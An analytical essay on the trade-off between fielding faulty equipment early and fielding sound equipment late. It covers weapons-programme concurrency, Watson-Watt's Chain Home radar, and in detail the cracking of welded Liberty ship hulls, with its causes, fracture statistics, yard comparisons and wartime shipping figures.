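# Was It Rational to Accept Unreliable Equipment in Wartime?

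## The choice between fielding equipment now and fielding it later

Governments at war often have to choose between equipment that is ready now but faulty and equipment that will be sound but late. Faulty equipment breaks down, needs repairs and sometimes kills the people who use it. People also die when equipment is late, because cargo stays on the quay and troops go without support. The Liberty ship, an American cargo ship of the Second World War, is the usual example because it shows both sides of this choice clearly. Shipyards launched thousands of them while German submarines were sinking Allied shipping, but some of the hulls cracked. Whether it was rational to accept such a fault depends on what the government gained in exchange.

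### What concurrency skips

A weapon normally goes through several stages before it reaches the troops. Glass (1988), in *Concurrent Weapons Development and Production*, a study for the US Congressional Budget Office, describes the American sequence. Officials first compare ways of meeting a military need and draft specifications and cost estimates. A contractor then builds prototypes to show that the idea works. In full-scale development, engineers finish the design and the military tests it. Development tests check under controlled conditions that the machine meets its technical specification, and operational tests try production-standard examples under realistic field conditions. In principle, the factory starts on the main order only after these tests. By then the design is mature, meaning that engineers have found and corrected most of its faults through testing and use.

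Concurrency means producing a weapon in quantity while engineers are still designing and testing it. Glass measures it as the share of the initial operational testing period that falls after managers approve production:

concurrency = (end of testing − production approval) ÷ (end of testing − start of testing) × 100

If testing runs for twelve months and managers approve production after the third month, concurrency is 75 per cent. Among American weapons of the 1970s, planned concurrency was 100 per cent for the Harpoon missile and zero for the F/A-18 fighter.

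A concurrent programme still tests its equipment, but the results come too late to act on before production begins. If a serious fault turns up, the manufacturer may have to stop the line and correct the equipment it has already made. Glass points out that this can take so long that the programme finishes later than a cautious one would have. Corrections can also be expensive, as they were for the C-5 cargo aircraft. Planners moved its entry into service forward from 1972 to 1969 and cut development short to meet the new date. In July 1969, six months after the US Air Force had agreed to buy a second batch, the wings developed cracks, and a modification programme followed.

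War makes the practice much more attractive. The US Navy developed and produced depth charges within four months during the First World War. In the Second World War, the P-47 fighter went into production within months of the start of its development, and the Manhattan Project compressed the design and production of the atomic bomb into three years.

The statistics do not settle whether concurrency is worthwhile on average. Across 14 major programmes, Glass found a correlation of 0.38 between concurrency and cost growth, which accounts for about 14 per cent of the variation in cost growth, and a correlation of only 0.12 between concurrency and delay. CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, found that neither planned nor actual concurrency predicted cost growth well, and warned that the result depends on how concurrency is defined.

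These figures cover only fourteen programmes and, more seriously, measure each one against its own plan. A missile that arrives a year behind an ambitious schedule may still arrive two years before a cautious programme would have delivered it. To address this, Glass suggested that the Department of Defense draw up a second plan, with little or no overlap, for each of its most concurrent projects, so that later analysts could compare the real programme with it. Wartime governments left few such plans, so anyone judging their decisions has to reconstruct the alternative.

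### Comparing the cost of delay with the cost of defects

A government is right to field equipment early when delay would do more harm than the defects that the delay would have removed. The harm from delay includes cargo not carried, battles fought without the equipment, and lives lost in the meantime, while defects cause failures, repairs, time out of service, and deaths among the users.

People who argue about famous failures tend to overlook that waiting removes only some defects. Testers have to think of the right test, and they often don't. Glass cites a review of 63 reports on American weapons testing between 1970 and 1986, which found incomplete test objectives, criteria and plans in 25 cases. According to the Defense Department's inspector general, the targets in some trials of the Aegis antimissile system did not represent the enemy threat realistically. Another six months of trials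 like those might have revealed very little. Other faults appear only after long wear, in bad weather, or when tired and half-trained crews use the equipment, so the only way to find them is to put it into service.

An example with invented numbers shows why it matters how many of the faults testing would find. Suppose an air force can have 100 transport aircraft today, or the same 100 after three more months of testing. Each aircraft carries 100 tons a month, so the fleet carries 10,000 tons a month and waiting would lose 30,000 tons. Suppose also that faults in the untested aircraft would lose 40,000 tons over the rest of the war through groundings, repairs and crashes. If testing would find all of those faults, the air force should wait. But if testing would find only the faults behind half of that loss, the other 20,000 tons would be lost either way. Waiting would then save 20,000 tons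 and lose 30,000, so the air force should take the aircraft now.

In this example, the break-even delay, at which the two losses are equal, is two months. If the testers could find the same faults in six weeks, waiting would mean losing only 15,000 tons, and the air force should wait.

Deaths are harder to add up than tons of cargo. A crash kills a known crew and produces an accident report, but the soldiers who die because a shipment came late are scattered across a front, and nobody lists the lack of aircraft as the cause. A fair comparison has to count both groups, even if it can only estimate the second. Counting only accidents will always make fielding equipment early look worse than it was.

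Financial estimates are one-sided in the same way. The Department of Defense estimated in April 2016 that concurrency had cost the F-35 fighter programme nearly $2 billion, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Modernization Program At Risk of Repeating F-35 Acquisition Mistakes, GAO Says*. That figure covers the cost of defects but not what American forces would have lost by flying older aircraft for longer, which we would need to know to judge whether the cost was too high.

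Delay also does more harm when the threat is greater, so a fault worth accepting in 1942 may be inexcusable in the same machine in 1950. *Weapon Systems* (1990), testimony from the GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, argued as the Cold War was ending that the changed security environment allowed the Department of Defense to wait until it knew more about whether its weapons worked.

### Sound decisions, good results and missed alternatives

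People arguing about wartime equipment tend to treat three questions as one: whether a decision was sound at the time, whether it turned out well, and whether the decision-makers overlooked a better option.

Two American programmes show why results are a poor guide to whether a decision was sound. The Pershing I missile of the 1960s was approved for production more than two years before field testing began, and Glass reports that it met its most critical performance and deployment goals without significant extra cost or delay. The Army's Division Air Defense gun, meant to shoot down helicopters and aircraft, also went into production well before its tests were complete. Those tests raised doubts about its effectiveness, especially at long range, and the programme ended in August 1985 after 146 guns had been bought. Both programmes gambled on an untested weapon, and we can't judge from the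 results alone how good the odds looked in either case.

Judging a decision as of the time it was made means considering what the decision-makers knew or could easily have learned. If only their actual knowledge counted, a ministry could excuse any failure by deliberately avoiding information. The same standard applies to claims of urgency. Glass notes that programme managers sometimes use concurrency to make up for earlier delays, or so that they will still be in post when the weapon arrives, and that contractors like it because the government commits production money sooner. GAO, in a later report on American missile defence, adds that once a production line is running there is pressure to keep it running. So a general who says that the front cannot wait may be right, but his saying so is weak evidence. What he had reason to believe about the enemy's timetable is better evidence.

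Besides fielding equipment now with its faults or later without them, it is often possible to field it now and add a cheap test or an early retrofit. In the example of the transport aircraft, suppose that mechanics could correct the discoverable faults in service, and that the workshop time and the failures before the repair came to a loss of 8,000 tons. The air force would lose 20,000 tons if it fielded the aircraft and left the faults alone, and 30,000 if it waited. A good retrofit therefore strengthens the case for early fielding and leaves very little case for ignoring the faults afterward.

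Economists and decision theorists call a choice dominated if it is worse than an available alternative in one respect and no better in any other. Skipping a test can be a dominated choice. If a factory needs a month to prepare its machine tools, a spare prototype could spend one week of that month in a test that would expose a dangerous fault. When the test costs next to nothing, an air force that skips it accepts the danger without saving time or a meaningful amount of money. Wartime urgency cannot justify skipping the test, because the aircraft would arrive on the same day either way.

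Most compromises are less clear-cut. SpaceNews reported that Lieutenant General Patrick O'Reilly, as director of the US Missile Defense Agency, told senators that the best balance was thorough ground testing followed by flight tests alongside low-rate production. Producing missiles slowly limits how many are faulty, but also how many are available. A government expecting an attack next month could reasonably reject this approach, though it would still have no good reason to skip the week of testing that had no drawback.

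### Watson-Watt's "third best"

Robert Watson-Watt, the Scottish scientist who led the development of British radar before the Second World War, made the classic case for speed. He advised, "Give them the third best to go on with", because "the second best comes too late, the best never comes". Glueckstein (2022) traces this wording, usually quoted as a wartime maxim, to Watson-Watt's 1959 memoir, *The Pulse of Radar*. There Watson-Watt calls it his "too oft-quoted slogan for radar development" and says that his "Cult of the Imperfect" was unconscious at first.

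The reasoning predates the memoir, though. Watson-Watt (1945) wrote in *British Radar in WW2* that the engineers of 1935 had shown they could quickly produce a workable system, but one whose "low engineering efficiency" would have ruled it out in almost any other circumstances.

That system was Chain Home, a line of radar stations along the British coast. The government authorised it in September 1935, while research continued, and had 20 stations working by September 1939. The first version could not detect aircraft below 1,000 feet, and operators had to do complex calculations to locate a target (Lynch, 2019, *The Chain Home Early Warning Radar System*). The stations also covered only one direction and could not guide a fighter close enough to a bomber to find it at night (Cortes, 2026, *The Strategy of the Boffins*). The Royal Air Force (RAF) added a second set of stations, Chain Home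 Low, to detect low-flying aircraft, and used human observers to follow raiders inland.

Some crude features served a purpose. Chain Home flooded a wide arc of sky with radio waves instead of sweeping a narrow beam across it, and critics considered this a makeshift. Watson-Watt admitted that his team could not have built a powerful beam in 1935, but he said they wanted the floodlight anyway because they first needed to watch the whole coast constantly. He said they kept it even after the beam became available.

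His slogan rests on several assumptions that people leave out when they quote it. One is that there is a deadline. Equipment can come "too late" only if an enemy is coming, and in 1935 the British had good reason to expect one, though they did not know when. Another is that the third best improves on what is already there. Lynch writes that the team fielded flawed equipment so long as it improved on the existing system and there was a reasonable chance of fixing the flaws. The existing system was very poor. Cortes notes that in the RAF's 1934 exercise, fighters intercepted only two of every five attacking aircraft.

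The slogan also doesn't cover testing, which Watson-Watt's sponsors did not skip. The Air Ministry received his proposal on 12 February 1935 and asked for a demonstration before it would pay for research. On 26 February his team detected a bomber by the reflected radio waves of a BBC transmitter. The test delayed research by two weeks. In 1936 the RAF began exercises at Biggin Hill to work out how controllers should direct fighters with radar information. These began before the first prototype station was built, so they did not hold up construction. The British therefore moved quickly without making a dominated choice.

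The case for fielding the third best assumes that a failure leaves users no worse off than if they had no equipment, and of its assumptions this one applies least well to other equipment. If Chain Home missed a low-flying bomber, the RAF was roughly where it had been before radar, relying on people with field glasses, and the fault put the radar operator in no extra danger. A ship whose hull breaks or a bomber whose engine catches fire can kill its crew, so the third best may be worse than nothing.

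## Liberty ships: how haste contributed to cracked hulls

In early 1941 the US Maritime Commission, the federal agency that ordered merchant ships, needed a cargo ship that new yards could build quickly. It adapted the plans of an old British tramp steamer to create the Liberty ship, which American yards welded instead of riveting as the British had. Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn*, counts 2,580 standard Liberties from 16 yards, plus 119 variants such as tankers.

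Much of the speed came from welding. Riveting requires overlapping plates, air compressors, hoses and pneumatic tools, which the new yards could largely do without. Welders could also join plates into large sections on the ground, where the work was easier, before cranes lifted the sections onto the hull. In April 1943 the Secretary of the Navy appointed a Board of Investigation to study the fractures. The Board thought that shipbuilders could not have reached their wartime speed and volume without welding (interim report in the U.S. Coast Guard's *Proceedings of the Merchant Marine Council*, 1944). The Board was not disinterested, since one of its four members was vice-chairman of the Maritime Commission, but few people have argued that the country could have riveted as many ships in the same time.

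### Why the hulls cracked

A ship in waves bends like a beam. When a crest lifts the middle of the hull, the ends droop and the deck stretches. Ships returning from the war zones often carried only ballast (water or other weight that steadies an empty ship), and some arrangements of ballast made the stretching worse. By April 1944, 20 ships had fractured right across the strength deck, the deck that carries most of the bending load, and 16 of them were in ballast.

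Stretching alone should not have broken them, because the Board found that the plating was stronger than international standards required. But stress in a steel deck concentrates around sharp corners, and the Liberty's cargo hatches were large holes in the deck with square corners. The Coast Guard's casualty records include examples of cracks at these corners. The *Valery Chkalov*, a Liberty in Soviet service, broke in two in December 1943 after cracks started in the forward corners of the No. 3 hatch. On the *Samuel Dexter* the following month, cracks ran from the corners of two hatches. The crew watched them open and close by an inch as the ship flexed in the waves, and abandoned her when the forecast worsened.

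A bad weld also concentrates stress, though on a smaller scale. A pore, gap or lump of slag leaves a notch in the metal, and the stress is highest at its tip. According to the Board, practically all the fractures began at such a notch or at an abrupt corner in the design.

Whether a notch did any harm depended on the steel. Tough steel stretches a little at the tip of a notch, which relieves the stress. Much of the steel in the wartime ships lost this ability in the cold and failed by brittle fracture, a sudden cracking with little prior stretching. Steelmakers had developed it for riveted ships. The US Senate's Special Committee Investigating the National Defense Program, in *Investigation of the National Defense Program* (1944), wrote that there had been no time for the research needed to find the best steel for welded ones. (Most people call it the Truman Committee, after its chairman,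 Harry Truman.)

Almost all of this steel passed the tests that buyers required, but those tests did not cover brittleness at a notch. Buyers had not yet recognised this property as important, according to a letter from the official Ship Structure Committee in *Investigation of Fracture in the T1 Tanker Capitan* (Williams and Meyerson, 1949), a government study of a wartime tanker that later broke up. Metallurgists, including a Cambridge team under Constance Tipper, recognised the importance of notch brittleness during the war. *US built merchant ship structural failures* (Sinclair, 2008), a summary of a chapter in Peter Elphick's book *Liberty*, reports that American steel contained less manganese relative to carbon than British steel and was more prone to this brittleness. Some batches were so sensitive that they could crack in tropical water.

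A crack could spread much farther in a welded hull than in a riveted one. A riveted hull consists of separate plates, so a crack that reaches the edge of one plate usually ends there. The Truman Committee compared such a hull to a patchwork quilt. Welding joined the plates into one continuous sheet with no edges to stop a crack, which could run across the deck and down both sides in an instant.

The timing of the cracks fits this account. The Board had recorded 679 incidents on welded ships of all types by May 1944, and 424 of them happened between December and March. But winter also brings heavier seas, so the figure does not separate the effect of cold from that of waves.

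### The *Schenectady*

In one famous failure, on the night of 16 January 1943, the tanker *Schenectady* broke in two in calm water at a dock in Portland, Oregon, with a noise that people heard a mile away. The ship had just finished its sea trials. The air was at about −3°C, the harbour water was at about 4°C, and the wind was light. *Schenectady T2 tanker*, a case history from the British welding research organisation TWI, describes how the fracture ran through the deck, the sides, the lengthwise bulkheads and the bottom girders. Only the bottom plating held. The ship folded on it like a hinge, and its middle rose out of the water.

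The crack had started at a defective weld, where a design detail already concentrated the stress. TWI puts the average stress in the deck at 68 newtons per square millimetre, a small fraction of what ordinary ship steel can bear in a standard tensile test.

Thompson and some other writers call the *Schenectady* a Liberty tanker, but she was a T2, a larger ship that the Maritime Commission had designed as a tanker from the start. The difference matters to anyone using her as evidence about Liberties, because the two types tended to crack in different places. TWI reports that half the fractures in T2s began in welds nowhere near a corner or other discontinuity in the design.

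Thompson found that ten ships before her, eight of them standard Liberties, had suffered a class I fracture, meaning one that caused the loss of the vessel or endangered it. But hers was the first to happen in public view, in front of a city of half a million people. When another tanker, the *Esso Manhattan*, broke in two near New York at the end of March, the Coast Guard's commandant asked for an inquiry, and the Navy set up the Board three weeks later.

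### How many ships cracked, and how many were lost

Writers give very different numbers for these failures, mostly because they count different things. The broadest count comes from the Board's final report of 1946, which covered 4,694 welded merchant ships of all types. TWI puts the number with fractures at 970. Cushing (2016), in *In defense of Henry J. Kaiser's WWII ship quality*, cites the Board's report for eight ships lost at sea and 26 deaths. The lecture notes *WWII Welded Merchant Vessel Structural Failures (Fleet-Wide)* list four of the eight as having broken in two and four as abandoned by their crews after a fracture. By these counts, about one ship in five cracked and about one in 590 was lost.

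| Count | Ships covered | Any fracture | Serious fractures | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board, interim, to April 1944 | 2,993 welded ships | 432 ships | 95 ships | 6 |
| Truman Committee, to May 1944 | 2,158 Liberties | 510 incidents | 103 incidents | not given |
| Board, final, 1946 | 4,694 welded ships | 970 ships | 127 ships | 8 |
| Thompson, to February 1946 | about 2,700 Liberties | 394 ships, minor cracks excluded | 103 ships | not given |

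The two counts of 103 match by coincidence. The Truman Committee counted incidents, and some ships had more than one. Nearly two years later, Thompson counted Liberties that had suffered at least one class I fracture. He found another 291 whose worst damage was a class II fracture, which does not immediately endanger the ship but could grow into a class I. The figure of 127 comes from a UNC Charlotte engineering case study that draws on the historian Christopher Tassava. Sinclair gives 132 class I failures, which may be the same record with repeat failures included.

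Cracking destroyed far fewer Liberty ships than the 200 or more that some accounts claim. Only eight welded ships of any type were lost to it, and even if every Liberty with a class I fracture had been a write-off, the total would be about half of 200. Yards repaired many of those Liberties, and even the *Schenectady* went back to sea. The claim probably comes from the number of Liberties lost in the war to all causes, including torpedoes, mines and collisions, which is close to the same figure.

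The table's figure of 26 deaths is uncertain. When the *John P. Gaines* broke up off Alaska in November 1943, the Coast Guard recorded ten men missing in a lifeboat, while the Truman Committee reported eleven dead. The death toll also leaves out lost shipping time, since a cracked ship that reached port still spent weeks in a repair yard instead of carrying cargo.

### What officials accepted, and what they overlooked

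Officials had decided early that the ships would not be perfect. The American Bureau of Shipping was the private body that inspected merchant ships and certified them as seaworthy for insurance. In a letter in early 1942, it told its inspectors and the shipyards that finishing serviceable ships early mattered more to the country than "the high measure of perfection required for full durability". Thompson, who takes the letter from a 1947 study, adds that the Maritime Commission's production division discussed the letter without objecting.

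He reads the letter as an instruction to put speed before safety, but its wording is narrower. A ship that wears out in ten years instead of twenty lacks full durability but is still serviceable, unlike one that breaks in two at the dock. The Bureau seems to have accepted a shorter life for the ships, which was sensible in wartime. The letter does not show that anyone expected hulls to break.

Many yards cut corners that the letter had not mentioned. Welders are supposed to join a ship's plates in a planned order so that the metal does not warp as it cools. The Board found that early in the war the yards generally ignored these plans wherever they seemed to slow production. After the *Schenectady* broke, C. E. Wilson of the War Production Board toured the yards and found poor supervision, poor craftsmanship and some outright fraud. Bonuses for fast work had encouraged a trick called slugging,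 in which a welder fills the groove between two plates with loose pieces of iron and covers them with a thin weld. Authorities in Baltimore charged nine welders with it. At Calship, the California Shipbuilding Corporation's yard in Los Angeles, unskilled welders had got skilled friends to take their qualifying tests.

The evidence suggests that careless work was only part of the problem. The Board's final report concluded that stresses locked into the hull by careless welding had not contributed materially to the failures. Sinclair mentions tests in which slugged welds held at least as well as correct ones, although Thompson says that slugging seriously weakens a joint. According to UNC Charlotte, the Board attributed 25 per cent of the fractures to faulty workmanship, 20 per cent to a mixture of bad workmanship and bad design, and the remaining 55 per cent to design so poor that perfect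 workmanship would hardly have helped.

Haste also affected the design, since the Commission had saved time by reusing the plans of a riveted ship. But some of the main faults would have been easier to avoid than others.

The square hatch corners were the easiest flaw to avoid. The Board noted that designers of riveted ships already considered it good practice to soften such corners. Rounding them in the 1941 drawings would have cost very little and barely delayed the ships. The square corners look much more like an oversight than a compromise made for speed.

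Some of the careless welding may not have saved time either. The Truman Committee concluded that the yards built faster overall once they started paying attention to details they had dismissed as unimportant. If so, ignoring those details made the ships worse without speeding up construction, although a foreman who had never built a welded ship could hardly have known that.

According to Sinclair, no researcher managed to reproduce the cracking of the steel in a laboratory until some time in 1944, and by then investigators had reports from hundreds of cracked ships to guide them. A government that had held back the Liberty for six months of trials in 1941 might well have learned nothing about the fault, because it appeared only when many ships went to sea in winter.

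One early warning came on a cold morning in February 1942, when a welder working on the *Ocean Justice*, a similar ship that an American yard was building for Britain, saw cracks spreading through the hull. The damage delayed the launch by two months. An inquiry could reasonably have begun then, at about the time of the Bureau's letter and more than a year before the Navy appointed its Board, and it would not have delayed any ships.

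### Did faster building cause more cracks?

Thompson tried to measure the effect of haste directly, using records from Calship. The yard's first Liberty took 1.73 million hours of labour and 273 days, and its last took about 475,000 hours and 48 days. He set aside 30 tankers and studied the other 306 ships, of which 63 fractured, 19 of them with class I fractures. For each ship he knew the hours of direct labour (work on the ship itself, not supervision and support), the keel-laying date, the length of war service and any fractures up to February 1946.

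He fitted these to a probit model, a standard way of estimating how several factors change the chance of a yes-or-no outcome. His estimate for a Calship Liberty was:

probability of a fracture = Φ(1.25 − 5.18*H* + 0.46*S* − 0.70*D* − 0.18*T*)

*H* is direct labour in millions of hours, *S* is years of service, and *T* is the date the keel was laid, in hundreds of days after the yard's first keel. *D* is 1 for keels laid from May 1943 onwards, when design changes had taken effect, and 0 for earlier ones. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, converts the sum in brackets into a probability. The minus sign before 5.18*H* means that ships built with less labour were more likely to crack.

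For a ship laid down in January 1943, 600 days after the yard's first, with 350,000 hours of direct labour and two and a half years of service, the sum is −0.49, which gives a 31 per cent probability of cracking. The design changes would have lowered this to about 12 per cent. For one of the earliest ships, with 1.25 million hours of labour, the probability is practically zero. Thompson likewise reports that the predicted risk rose from zero to almost one third as labour per ship fell, and that the design changes cut it to about 0.1.

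These figures come from Thompson's 1997 working paper, which he revised for journal publication in 2001. They show a strong association, but labour hours are a poor measure of haste, since a ship can take fewer hours because the crew skimped or had better equipment. Thompson mainly argues that hours fell because Calship acquired bigger cranes, larger assembly areas and automatic welding machines. The welding machines may have produced weaker welds in late 1942, which would be a fault of new technology more than of haste. The model also does not account for where each ship sailed, and a winter in the North Atlantic was much harder on a hull than a winter off Australia.

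Thompson places the first design changes between February and April 1943, but the Truman Committee dates the order for rounded hatch corners to 12 August 1943 and the crack-stopping slots to February 1944. The Board saw workmanship improve from January 1943. Some of the drop that Thompson credits to design may therefore be due to better welding.

### Why some fast yards built sound ships

The Truman Committee published fracture rates for each yard up to May 1944, and the fastest yards did not consistently have the worst rates. This suggests that speed alone did not cause the cracks. Here are the rates for the four largest producers, next to Thompson's figures for labour and building time.

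| Yard | Liberties with fractures | Fewest labour hours on one ship | Fastest ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richmond No. 2, California | 8% | 302,000 | 25 days |
| Bethlehem-Fairfield, Baltimore | 10% | 412,000 | 28 days |
| Oregon, Portland | 33% | 294,000 | 20 days |
| Calship, Los Angeles | 43% | 406,000 | 31 days |

The table leaves out the *Robert E. Peary*, which Richmond No. 2 built in about a week as a publicity stunt. Richmond No. 2 and Oregon were both very fast, and the industrialist Henry Kaiser owned both, yet Oregon's fracture rate was four times as high. Calship was slower than either and had the highest rate of the four. Richmond No. 1, next door to No. 2, had the lowest rate of all the yards, with fractures in 8 of 116 ships, or 7 per cent.

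The committee's rates include trivial cracks and leave out 503 of the 2,158 Liberties delivered by then, 162 of them from Calship. Calship's 75 cracked ships were at least 22 per cent of all the Liberties it had delivered, close to the 21 per cent in Thompson's data. That is still higher than the rate at Richmond No. 2, which would have been only 18 per cent even if every omitted ship from that yard had cracked. Calship also had more of the most serious fractures, with 19 incidents among its 173 ships in the count, compared with 8 among the 288 from Richmond No. 2.

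Temperature in the yard explains little of the variation in cracking rates between yards. The New England yard in Maine had a rate of 22.1 per cent, almost identical to the 21.5 per cent at the Houston yard in Texas. Among yards with more than a couple of ships, one in Alabama had the highest rate, with 10 of 19 ships cracking.

Temperature at sea is a more plausible explanation for Calship's record. The committee warned that some yards had sent more of their ships to Alaska and the North Atlantic, where the worst incidents happened, and that readers should allow for this. Sinclair adds that Liberties in Soviet service cracked more often than those under American crews, while British and Norwegian crews had fewer failures. He suggests that experienced officers handled their ships more gently in storms. One would need to compare the voyages of Calship's and Richmond's ships to find out how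 far routes and crews account for Calship's record.

Workmanship probably mattered too. Wilson found the fraudulent welding tests at Calship, and complaints about inspection at the Oregon yard were serious enough for the committee to hold public hearings there. It concluded that inspection across the yards had often been too lax and that superiors had sometimes failed to support their inspectors. But Bethlehem-Fairfield, where Wilson caught welders misusing their machines, had a good record. Sinclair's explanation is that the yard used some riveting in its hulls. People at the time also suspected that the Bethlehem company kept its best steel for its own yard.

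Thompson's result and the committee's table can both be right. At Calship, ships built with less labour cracked more often, perhaps because of how that yard saved labour. Richmond saved even more labour without the same cracking. Four yards are too few to prove much, but they suggest that a fast programme could have had far fewer cracked ships without slowing down.

### Correcting the ships without stopping the yards

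The Maritime Commission kept the programme running while the Board investigated. Its engineers changed the plans, and the yards worked the changes into the ships they were building. The engineers rounded the square hatch corners to spread the stress that had concentrated there, and moved a ladder that had required an opening in a heavily loaded part of the deck.

Engineers expected that some cracks would still start, so they made other changes to keep them short. On new ships, builders separated the deck from the side of the hull and joined the two with riveted angle bars, so that a crack in the deck would stop at the edge. On finished ships, workers cut long slots through the deck plating and covered them with steel straps. A patent for the device, *Method and means for arresting the cracking of the plates*, describes rivets holding the strap to the plating on both sides of the slot. The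 strap carried the load across the slot, while the gap in the plating stopped the crack. These riveted joints restored a few of the seams that welding had removed. The Board called for four such joints along the middle of each Liberty's deck.

The slots were easy to build into a new ship but expensive to add to an existing one. About 1,000 existing Liberties received them, according to Sinclair. The Board reported in June 1944 that this work was going ahead as fast as military needs allowed, so many unmodified ships stayed in service in the meantime. The previous winter had been the worst of the war for failures, with 20 class I failures in January 1944 and 138 failures of all classes in March.

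The changes did little to disrupt the yards. An average Liberty took just over 50 days to build in June 1943 and about 42 days a year later. Between July 1943 and the start of May 1944, while most of these orders were coming in, the yards delivered 1,005 Liberties. Output of all merchant ships fell from 158 a month in 1943 to 144 a month in early 1944, but by then many yards were switching to the more complex Victory ship.

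The newer ships had a much better record. Among welded ships of all types, the committee counted about 32 incidents for every 100 delivered before July 1943 and 9 for every 100 delivered afterwards. The committee acknowledged that the later ships had spent less time at sea, which explains part of the difference. UNC Charlotte reports that no ship with the riveted bars at the deck edge ever failed in service.

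Even so, the committee advised against using Liberties as troopships or hospital ships except in a great emergency, and then only with extra strengthening and a proper convoy. A fracture could kill far more people on a transport carrying hundreds of soldiers than on a cargo ship with a few dozen sailors.

The repairs could not change the steel in ships already afloat. The letter accompanying Williams and Meyerson's report calls the slots and straps "only a defensive solution" and says research had found no other remedy for existing vessels. Williams and Meyerson were examining the *Capitan*, which had served the US Navy as a small tanker. She broke in two off the American coast in December 1948, when the air temperature fell from 69°F to about 35°F in less than twelve hours. Her plates still met the standards for strength and ductility.

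## Liberty ships: what waiting would have cost

Weighing the cracked hulls against the harm delay would have caused requires knowing which part of the ship was still unready in 1941, because waiting could have improved only that part.

### An old ship built in a new way

The Liberty ship used mostly familiar technology. In the autumn of 1940, a British mission came to North America to order at least 60 cargo ships of about 10,000 deadweight tons each, and brought plans from a shipyard in Sunderland. *Workhorse of the Fleet* (Bourneuf 1990), a history published by the American Bureau of Shipping, traces these plans to the Depression, when British builders tested model hulls in tanks to find shapes that needed less coal. The Sunderland yard had used the results in the *Dorington Court*, and the wartime plans were for a slightly narrower ship than that one.

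Admiral Emory Land, chairman of the Maritime Commission, later claimed that the design dated from 1879. That date suits the engine better than the hull. The Liberty had a triple-expansion reciprocating engine, in which steam pushes pistons in three cylinders in turn, and tramp steamers had used such engines since about 1880. It produced 2,500 horsepower and drove the ship at 11 knots. A steam turbine would have been faster, but the US Navy needed all the turbines that American factories could make. The Truman Committee gave two "compelling reasons" for choosing the design: the plans already existed, and the Commission could get the engines without taking turbines and diesels from warships.

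The old engine had other advantages. Many seagoing engineers already knew how to run it. Factories made its parts to a common standard, so mechanics could take pistons from a wrecked Liberty and fit them in another whose engine had come from a different coast.

The Commission knowingly accepted a ship that was worse in several respects. Its first specification left out the gyrocompass, the radio direction finder, the fire detection system and the emergency generator, although builders later restored some of these. Land called the British type a ship with a five-year life, while the Commission's standard ships were meant to last twenty. These were compromises of the kind Watson-Watt recommended, and none of them made a hull likely to break.

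The Liberty ship combined a fairly mature design with an immature method of construction, and only the construction method carried much risk of cracking. Gibbs & Cox, a New York firm of naval architects, redrew the riveted British ship for welding. New yards with mostly inexperienced workers then had to weld hundreds of these hulls, which nobody had done before.

### What waiting could have meant in 1941

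The Commission had several alternatives to the faulty Liberty, but a perfected Liberty was not available in 1941. The most obvious alternative was to build the Commission's standard C-1 or C-2 cargo ships instead of the British tramp, and Land compared these options in a memorandum for President Roosevelt on 29 November 1940.

| | British tramp | C-1 or C-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadweight tons | 9,500 | 9,500 |
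| Speed | 10 knots | 15 to 16 knots |
| Cost per ship | $1.4–1.6 million | $2.25–2.5 million |
| First delivery | after 11 months | after 15 months |
| Output after that | 100 a year from 27 building berths | 50 a year from 25 berths |

By these estimates, two years after the order the Allies would have had either about 108 tramps or about 38 standard ships. Even if the extra speed let a standard ship carry 50 percent more cargo in a year than a tramp, the 38 would have carried only as much as 57 tramps. Building them would also have meant competing with the Navy for machinery.

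Land still preferred the standard ships for American use. He wanted to turn to the tramp "only if compelled to do so", because he remembered the obsolete ships left over from the First World War. Roosevelt overruled him at the end of December and announced a programme of 200 emergency ships on 3 January 1941.

The Commission's engineers then spent a few days drawing an alternative. It would carry as much as the British ship, but its hull had straighter lines, so fewer plates needed bending. Most people at a meeting on 8 January liked it. William Francis Gibbs of Gibbs & Cox warned that it would take longer to start, and others replied that faster building later might make up the time. Howard Vickery, the Commission's vice-chairman, chose the British plans. He thought that bending the extra frames would add only a little labour, and that it was risky to adopt a hull nobody had tried at sea.

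The more mature design could also be started sooner, so Vickery did not have to trade reliability for speed. He may have given up some output later in the war, if the straighter hull was easier to build. But the American alternative would also have been welded and would probably have had similar trouble with steel and workmanship.

In July 1941, when no Liberty ship's hull was much more than half finished, an article in a Washington newspaper called the ships ideal targets for bombers and submarines. It reported that some people wanted to scrap the programme and others wanted more powerful engines. A Commission official replied that turbine and gear production through 1943 would not meet even the needs of the Navy and the standard ships. A faster Liberty would therefore have had to wait for new turbine factories.

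A more promising alternative was to build the same ship with more rivets. Canadian yards did this, following the British plans closely. Bourneuf writes that the Bethlehem-Fairfield yard in Baltimore planned from the start to rivet the seams between the plates and weld only the frames to the plates. Riveted seams tend to stop cracks, and the yard had one of the lower fracture rates. Riveting did not obviously slow the yard down. According to Thompson, its last Liberty took 465,000 hours of labour and 40 days, while the last one from Calship took 475,000 hours and 48 days.

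This weakens the claim that the country had to choose between all-welded ships and far fewer ships. A few riveted seams in each hull might have prevented many of the worst fractures without adding much construction time. But Bethlehem was an experienced shipbuilder. The other new yards would have needed more riveters and riveting tools, and nobody knows how many of them could have done the same in 1941.

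The remaining choice was to hold the ships back for trials of welded hulls, which might well have missed the fault.

### Shipping losses and new construction

When the first Liberties entered service, the Allies were losing ships much faster than American yards could replace them. The Allies lost 6.4 million deadweight tons in the first half of 1942, according to *Liberty Ships Part 2* (2021), an article on the naval history blog Naval Gazing. The Maritime Commission had planned to build 5 million tons in all of 1942, and it delivered about 2.6 million in the first half.

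Deliveries then rose quickly. The Truman Committee gives 8.1 million deadweight tons for 1942 and 19.2 million for 1943. The approximate half-year totals below combine its figures with those in the United States Maritime Commission's *Report to Congress for the Period Ended June 30 1943* (1944).

| Period | Ships delivered | Million deadweight tons |
|---|---|---|
| January–June 1942 | 228 | 2.6 |
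| July–December 1942 | 518 | 5.5 |
| January–June 1943 | 879 | 8.8 |
| July–December 1943 | 1,017 | 10.4 |

These totals cover all types of merchant ship, including tankers and tugs. Of the 1,397 ships delivered in the twelve months to June 1943, 999 were Liberties.

The American merchant fleet shrank from nearly 12 million deadweight tons in December 1941 to about 11.75 million the following July, then grew to about 20 million by June 1943. Sources conflict on when the Allied fleet as a whole began to grow, perhaps because they count different kinds of ship or loss. According to Naval Gazing, new ships nearly matched losses in July 1942 and exceeded them from September onward, except in November. But the United States Maritime Commission reported a net Allied loss of about a million tons over the year to June 1943, and said American yards more than made up the losses only after that. On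 either account, the Allies had no surplus of ships in 1942.

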